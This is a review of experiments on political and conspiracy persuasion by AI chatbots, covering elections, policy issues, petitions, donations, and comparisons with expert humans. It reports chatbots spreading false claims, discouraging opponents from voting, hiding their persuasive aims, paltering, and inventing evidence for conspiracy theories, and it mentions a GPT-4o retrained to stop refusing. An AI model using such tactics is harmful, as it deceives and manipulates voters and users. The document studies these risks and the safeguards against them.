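Some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland had instructions to avoid facts and reasoned argument. One that supported Carney compared him to a ship's captain and a skilled gardener instead. Under these instructions, the gap between the groups shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland, so most of the effect didn't come from the chatbot's friendly manner. Because the instructions ruled out both facts and reasoning, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

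The chatbots sometimes made false claims, more often when arguing for the right-wing candidate. An AI model with web access scored their statements for accuracy from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. Among chatbots that were free to use facts, the one for the right-wing candidate scored about 2 points lower in Canada and 6 in Poland. The researchers also had twelve other models write opening replies for Harris and for Trump, and the pro-Trump replies were again less accurate. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A model arguing for Trump may also repeat claims by Trump and his supporters that fact-checkers have rejected.

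Part of the gap could come from the scoring. The checking model gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and 0 to one praising Harris's transparency, mainly for bias. It gave a lower score to another passage, about Trump's education policy, partly for leaving out the drawbacks. Such scores penalize one-sidedness as well as falsehood, and a campaigner may be entitled to be one-sided. But the checker did not seem to favor either party. On a set of news articles, its ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers at least as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of its verdicts on the chatbots to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. The US gap is therefore probably real, though the figure of 22.5 points is less exact than it looks.

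### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The policy experiments, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, were much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. The paper reports average shifts on this scale. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

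The average persuasive effect was about nine points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. This conflicts with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, which makes a real difference easier to detect. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

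The main aim was to find out which features of an AI make it persuasive, so the researchers varied four of them.

**Model size.** Ten times as much computing power in training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive overall. The gain was clearest, at 1.8 points, among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the gain almost certainly came from OpenAI's post-training. Developers may therefore make a model more persuasive without intending to.

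**Post-training for persuasion.** The researchers tried two methods on open models. The first, training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations from their first study, had almost no effect. The second used a reward model, a separate AI model that picked each reply from a dozen or more drafts. They made it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a particular reply would change the participant's mind, given the conversation so far.

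Using a reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the companies' models, possibly because their drafts are more alike and leave less to choose from. A better version of this method could probably add more, since this one chose only among replies written under the same instructions. The reward model scored replies only by their predicted effect, so a true claim had no advantage over an equally persuasive false one.

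**Instructions.** Each system prompt told the model to use one of eight approaches. Some came from research on persuasion between people, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to give facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic prompt, though they may work better when people use them, because listeners could find a person more sincere.

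Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each extra fact-checkable claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions the team tested.

**Personalisation.** Many people have feared tailored political messages since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for them after the 2016 US election and Brexit referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts had already found that tailored messages from an earlier model, GPT-4, were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024).

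In the Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues told one chatbot not to respond to the participant's concerns or adjust to their replies, and it did almost as well as the others. The sample was small enough that the true loss could have been as much as six points out of ten, so this result alone is weak evidence. Together, the three studies suggest that a campaign would gain far more from a better supply of facts than from knowing its audience.

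### Persuasive methods made the AI less accurate

Using a model with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. They rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
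|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, on open models | +0.3, possibly zero | +4.9 |

The second row shows that telling a model to use facts made its claims less accurate. The prompt raised GPT-4o's output from fewer than ten claims per conversation to more than 25, and a model making that many claims probably runs out of accurate ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The data mostly support him. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one large model to make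 things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

If the errors are a by-product, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Developers might lose little persuasive effect by instructing a model to be accurate or penalising false claims in the reward model. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

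But an operator who cared only about persuasion would have little reason to take this trouble. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. In the average condition, chatbots made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

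### Did the AI manipulate the participants?

What participants knew matters if manipulation is hidden influence. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the election experiments, describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. This seems to be wrong for the US experiment. Lin and colleagues report in their methods that they told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only at the end.

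Few people could have believed for long that the chatbot was neutral, since it spent most of the conversation praising one candidate. But someone who thinks a source is neutral may give its first claims more weight than a campaigner's, and the chatbot's first messages were also its least accurate. On the hidden-influence account, a political campaign that introduced its chatbot this way would be manipulating voters, even if most of them soon realized it was promoting a candidate.

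The clearest manipulation in either study concerned turnout. Lin and colleagues told the US chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to give the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home, for instance that one vote makes no difference. The same chatbot would tell one person that voting is a civic duty and another that it is pointless, depending only on which candidate they preferred. One pro-Trump chatbot openly offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". This fits Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to whether the reasons one gives are good, even though the influence wasn't hidden.

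The chatbots made their own side's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no measurable effect on the other side's supporters. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told the chatbots only to avoid encouraging opponents to vote.

The false claims are harder to judge. The researchers asked for facts in the election experiments, and asked for fabrication in only one condition of the policy experiments. On accounts that require intent, most of the false claims were therefore just errors. On Tarsney's account, the judgment depends instead on whether the AI led people away from what they would choose if well informed, which neither study measured. An experimenter could test this by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing whether opinions moved back.

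Participants responded to evidence more than to stories or moral appeals, and defenders of AI persuasion can point out that rational persuasion should work this way. But participants mostly had to take the evidence on trust, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than their accuracy did. People may have treated a long list of claims as evidence in itself. That is sensible with a human speaker, because someone who can cite twenty relevant facts has usually studied the subject, but much less so with a chatbot.

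### From opinions to petitions and donations

Both studies measured survey answers, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what participants did. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with AI models about real petitions, such as one by the civil liberties group Liberty against facial recognition. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation.

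After about seven minutes of conversation, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from the bonus they had earned. The effects on signing were at least as large as those in many studies of face-to-face canvassing, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

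Surprisingly, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting them to sign it. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. The correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight strategies. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and prompt.

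Opinions and actions may still be related. All eight strategies worked about equally well at getting signatures, and a correlation is hard to detect when results differ so little. Much of the pattern can also be explained by who responded. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who already did. These supporters needed a push to act more than they needed more facts. In the US election experiment, chatbots similarly won over opponents and made supporters keener to vote.

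Some of these strategies look more like manipulation than anything in the policy experiments. One led people through a series of small commitments, so that refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. Another had them imagine how they would regret doing nothing, and a third described them as the sort of person who acts on their values. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. But the AI was mostly getting people to act on views they already held, which on Tarsney's account is a reason for less concern. Another strategy, helping someone plan when and how to sign, seems harmless, and it came second with 21.2 points.

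A campaign that stuck to information would therefore still get about two thirds of the extra signatures that the mixed strategy produced. Signing a petition is easy, though, and these results may not carry over to actions that take more effort.

### Arguing by telephone

A telephone campaign can call people directly, without waiting for them to open a chatbot on a screen. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary of an experiment since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes how an AI spoke by phone with about 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, gives more detail. The calls lasted two or three minutes and were about US spending on either defence or help for the poor. The system turned the person's speech into text, passed it to GPT-4o and read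 out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked for the person's opinion, then argued for the opposite one.

On average, people moved towards the position the AI argued for, and moved further on defence than on help for the poor. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no overall difference. Female-sounding voices did seem less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The researchers call this finding important, but according to Век it comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

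The participants had agreed to take part and knew beforehand that they would be talking with an AI, although the voice didn't identify itself as one during the call. If a campaign phoned strangers, many would probably hang up, and AI has been less persuasive in ordinary use than in experiments where people are paid to listen.

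## AI against expert human persuaders

The experiments on voters compared chatbots with one another, with written messages or with no persuasion. But campaigns already employ professional persuaders, and AI matters less if it only matches them. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely between studies (described in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

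Newer models do better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten British policy questions from 0 to 100. They were then matched with a live partner, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. They exchanged messages for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 tests on 707 issues.

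| Opponents | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

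The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

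AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. The best individual human scored an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The human estimate is rough, because nobody held more than a few dozen conversations and the statistical method pulls individual scores towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 human scores were significantly above the AI's. If the humans had been as good as the AI, about 16 would be expected by chance.

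The format probably favored the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, but here they had to type. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Someone texting voters for a real campaign could paste from a file of prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to friends or doctors, whom people already trust. Linch calls such set-ups "quite contrived", which is fair, though a campaign that used AI to text strangers would look a lot like this experiment.

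### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment was an attempt to close the gap. First, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said in their place.

After the coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

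In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In some later conversations, the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. These limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, to about the same level as the coached debaters'. The estimated difference was 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

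This comparison is the study's best evidence about why AI wins, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slow or the fast AI. The slowed AI was the same model, with whatever skill it had in choosing arguments or striking the right tone, but it was only about as persuasive as the human experts. The AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how quickly. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

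Their explanation is that a fast writer can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so sounding certain doesn't explain its lead. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

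The coached debaters' result fits this explanation less well. The study reports that 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. Yet they were roughly as persuasive as an AI that made about 12. Either each claim persuades more when a person makes it, or something besides the number of claims matters.

People may argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. In the contest with the debaters, nobody told participants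 what their partner was, but 300 words arriving in under a second strongly suggested an AI. Participants rated the slowed AI as more humanlike, so they may have argued with it more. That would explain part of its loss without reference to claims.

### False claims worked as well as true ones

The findings on accuracy matter most for citizens' autonomy. False claims did little to make listeners suspect their partner of making things up, and listeners felt they had learned just as much from them as from true ones. False claims were also about as strongly associated with a change of mind. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when AI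 argued for or against conspiracy theories.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about speed, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how accurate the claims were. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others far less, and the models may have differed in other ways that affected persuasion. The question about lying can also miss milder doubts, since a listener may doubt a figure without concluding that her partner invented it.

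Participants also had little opportunity to check anything. They received 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. The ban on copying applied to listeners too, so they couldn't paste a claim into a search engine, and the website ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes. They had no particular reason to check either, since nothing depended on whether they ended up with the right opinion about British policy. A voter about to cast a ballot might take more care, but she would also have to notice which of the 37 claims needed checking, and this evidence suggests people are bad at that.

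### Can persuasion by volume be rational?

There is a good case that it can. The AI put its claims on the screen in plain words, and listeners could reread them, dispute them or leave after the second turn. Most didn't check the claims, but people rarely check most of what they read in a newspaper either. *Opportunity costs and resource allocation problems*, a philosophical paper on how people should manage limited resources across several lines of inquiry, starts from the point that no finite mind could process all the evidence in the world. If checking one claim takes time from a more important question, it may be reasonable to leave the claim unchecked. People also have some defences. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do.

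The opposing case starts from the stricter definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, under which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence given to people "withstands their rational scrutiny". Evidence that nobody has scrutinised doesn't meet that standard. And since an AI can produce 37 claims in minutes for either side of almost any policy question, the number of claims doesn't show which side is right.

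Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or listeners may treat the length of the list as a sign of its quality. The first two explanations imply that people respond to what the AI tells them, even if some of it is false, while the third implies that they respond to how many claims there are. An experimenter could test this by giving people either 37 weak claims or 12 strong ones, or by letting some of them read the same claims at their own pace.

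Both sides are partly right, because the first argument is mostly about the listener and the second is mostly about the process. Someone who accepts the AI's case without checking it may be doing the best she can in 14 minutes. The process still fails her if falsehoods would have persuaded her just as much. People can inspect and reject a reason only if they have a realistic chance to do so. A 300-page planning report also contains more than most voters will check, but it stays the same while they read it, and journalists and opponents can look for mistakes on their behalf, which they can't do when the claims are made in a private conversation.

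A talkative chatbot isn't necessarily manipulative, because its developer may want to inform people and honestly think that more information is better. On Klenk's account, a campaign would be manipulating voters if it chose long, fast replies because listeners couldn't keep up with them, since it wouldn't care whether the claims gave them good reasons. In either case, as Hackenburg and colleagues conclude, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and run these systems than on the audience.

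### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. After talking to a canvasser or the model for about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

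Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. Linch thinks this substantially overstates the result, because only fractions of a pound were at stake. The firm's own figures support the objection, since its 22,583 donors gave about £36 each, and they gave their own money rather than a bonus they had just received.

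The AI had instructions to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, information about the issue had been among the worst ways to get people to sign. Facts about the effect of the action may work better, but this experiment didn't compare strategies, so it can't show whether the facts or something else about the AI made the difference.

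The AI may have used potentially manipulative tactics that its instructions didn't mention. Participants thought it had done more than the canvassers to lead them through a series of small commitments and to make them anticipate regret. But they rated the AI higher on all seven tactics they were asked about, and also found it more empathetic, so the researchers suspect that the ratings partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

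### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of the participants in the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 answered again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

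The remaining shift is small, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that participants in such studies only say what they think the researchers want to hear, since that effect probably wouldn't last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, but the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. This is weak evidence that the persuasion was rational, because both remaining effects are small and uncertain, and people can also hold on to a false claim that they thought about carefully.

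Because the effect fades so quickly, a conversation in the spring would do very little for a vote in November. Most of the value to a campaign would lie in the last few weeks, when every other campaign is also competing for voters' attention. The participants had volunteered for a study that paid about £12 an hour, but Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, but nobody yet knows whether repeated, openly persuasive conversations would keep the effect from fading.

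## Conspiracy theories, accuracy instructions and warnings to users

If listeners can't tell an AI's true claims from its false ones, being right may not help it persuade them. Conspiracy theories are a good test of this, because most are false and corrections usually do little to change belief in them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell sharply, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The average reduction was smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, in the AI Trials Observatory, a running review of randomised trials that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released in November 2026, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

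Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when the AI's replies were half as long, when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation, and when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning. However, most versions in the first experiment had only about 130 participants, which is roughly enough to detect a halving of the effect, so a smaller reduction could easily have gone unnoticed.

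### When the AI argues for the theory

In all these experiments the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, so they can't show whether false arguments would have been just as persuasive. Costello and colleagues tested arguments for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the four experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence.

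| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against it (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
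| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as persuasive at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no real difference. The standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as a version that the research group FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse. Lying more did not clearly make models more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. The two models also differ in many other ways.

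Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against. They also said the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed hearing support for something they half believed. If so, a company whose chatbot misled users in this way might not lose their trust.

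The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a falsehood can damage their reputation. However, no one had to publish anything, so the experiment measured only intentions.

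Corrections also worked. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have made things up. They also talked to a second AI, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. On Tarsney's account, which depends on what people would choose if well informed, the reversal is fairly strong evidence of manipulation. It isn't conclusive, because the second AI was also persuasive and spoke last. Outside a study, hardly anyone has a second AI check their conversations and correct false claims.

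### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive, but its arguments for them lost roughly two thirds of their effect.

There were two reasons for the loss. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false, so the model had little honest evidence to use. The instruction did little to weaken the case against the theories, because only 4.5% of the standard model's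 claims against them were false.

Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately, and they compared its participants with groups recruited at another time. The drop is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't matter much. The drop also suggests that the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in the British policy experiments mainly hurts whoever has the weaker evidence.

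An accuracy instruction does much less about claims that are true but selective. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims for the theory were most accurate, and found that belief still rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The AI could palter, which means picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone who checked each claim separately would find little to object to, and the same goes for the chatbot that tells Ana only true things in favour of the rent cap.

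An accuracy instruction also works best when the facts are settled. Participants raised the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a truthful answer about that depends on a judgement of how much the evidence supports. On a rent cap, both sides can make an accurate case. The instruction would then keep both sides from inventing statistics and favour neither, which is probably what a fair campaign needs.

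Operators who want to mislead people will leave out the accuracy instruction. Chatbots that haven't been set up to mislead seem to do fairly well. Huo (2026) reported in National Public Radio's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But if an operator orders a model to lie, only the model's own training can prevent it.

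OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues included in the fourth experiment, had such training. When told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, it tried to promote it in only 21% of conversations. It openly refused in 16% and argued against the theory in 62%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time, so a dishonest operator could use one of those instead.

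GPT-5.2's behaviour would be harder to defend on political questions. Few people would mind a model disobeying an order to argue that the Earth is flat. But a tenants' group might pay for a chatbot to argue for a rent cap and find that it argued against one, because the developer had trained it to treat the economics as settled. If the chatbot openly refused, the group could at least look for another supplier.

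### Labels on AI-written messages

Other safeguards try to protect the listener regardless of what the operator wants. The simplest, and the one lawmakers have most often chosen, is a label saying that a message comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

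Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so doubt about the label doesn't explain the result. Calling the model an expert may have offset any distrust of machines. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label helps people resist false claims.

Labels on images do seem to work. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in what AI-generated images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It makes sense that labels would affect images more than arguments, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

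Labels on chatbots mostly repeat what people already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. In every group, at least 98% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

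A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. This halved the effect, to 6.3 points. All participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them, so the sponsor's name doesn't explain the difference. Some people in the third group may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the goal. The experiment can't separate that reaction from the effect of learning the goal, and a campaign that was open about its aims might lose less of its persuasive effect.

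### Warnings about AI

Users can be warned about AI persuasion without anyone revealing a chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning only a few sentences long. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, one on housing policy and the other on fifteen other political questions, 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their political views. Some of them read the warning first.

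Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). This was a difference of only about two points on the 100-point scale, because even people who saw no warning didn't change their views much. Some participants in the second experiment also read which position the model would argue for, but this added no detectable protection. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

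*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a longer lesson, a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI in several realistic scenarios. Participants scored higher on AI literacy afterwards, but that didn't predict who resisted persuasion, so it isn't clear how it works.

A warning can also make people resist good information. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed not to make anything up, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others read a stronger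 warning that also covered the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Without a warning, people moved 1.20 points from their misconceptions towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. The lighter partisan warning reduced this shift by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. The stronger warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots. A more even-handed notice, which said that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, reduced the shift significantly less than either partisan warning.

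The stronger warning was itself a case of paltering, because DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs but showed each side the half of Altman's record that it would dislike. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump. A politician who expects chatbots to contradict him could very easily do the same thing, and Trump already calls AI "woke".

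### Resisting AI or judging it better

A good safeguard would make people harder to mislead but no less open to accurate information. The accuracy instruction comes closest, since it weakened the AI's case for conspiracy theories but not its case against them. The corrections in the fourth experiment were similarly selective, because they undid the effect of the AI that promoted the theories but preserved the effect of the one that rebutted them. Neither safeguard requires users to judge which claims are true.

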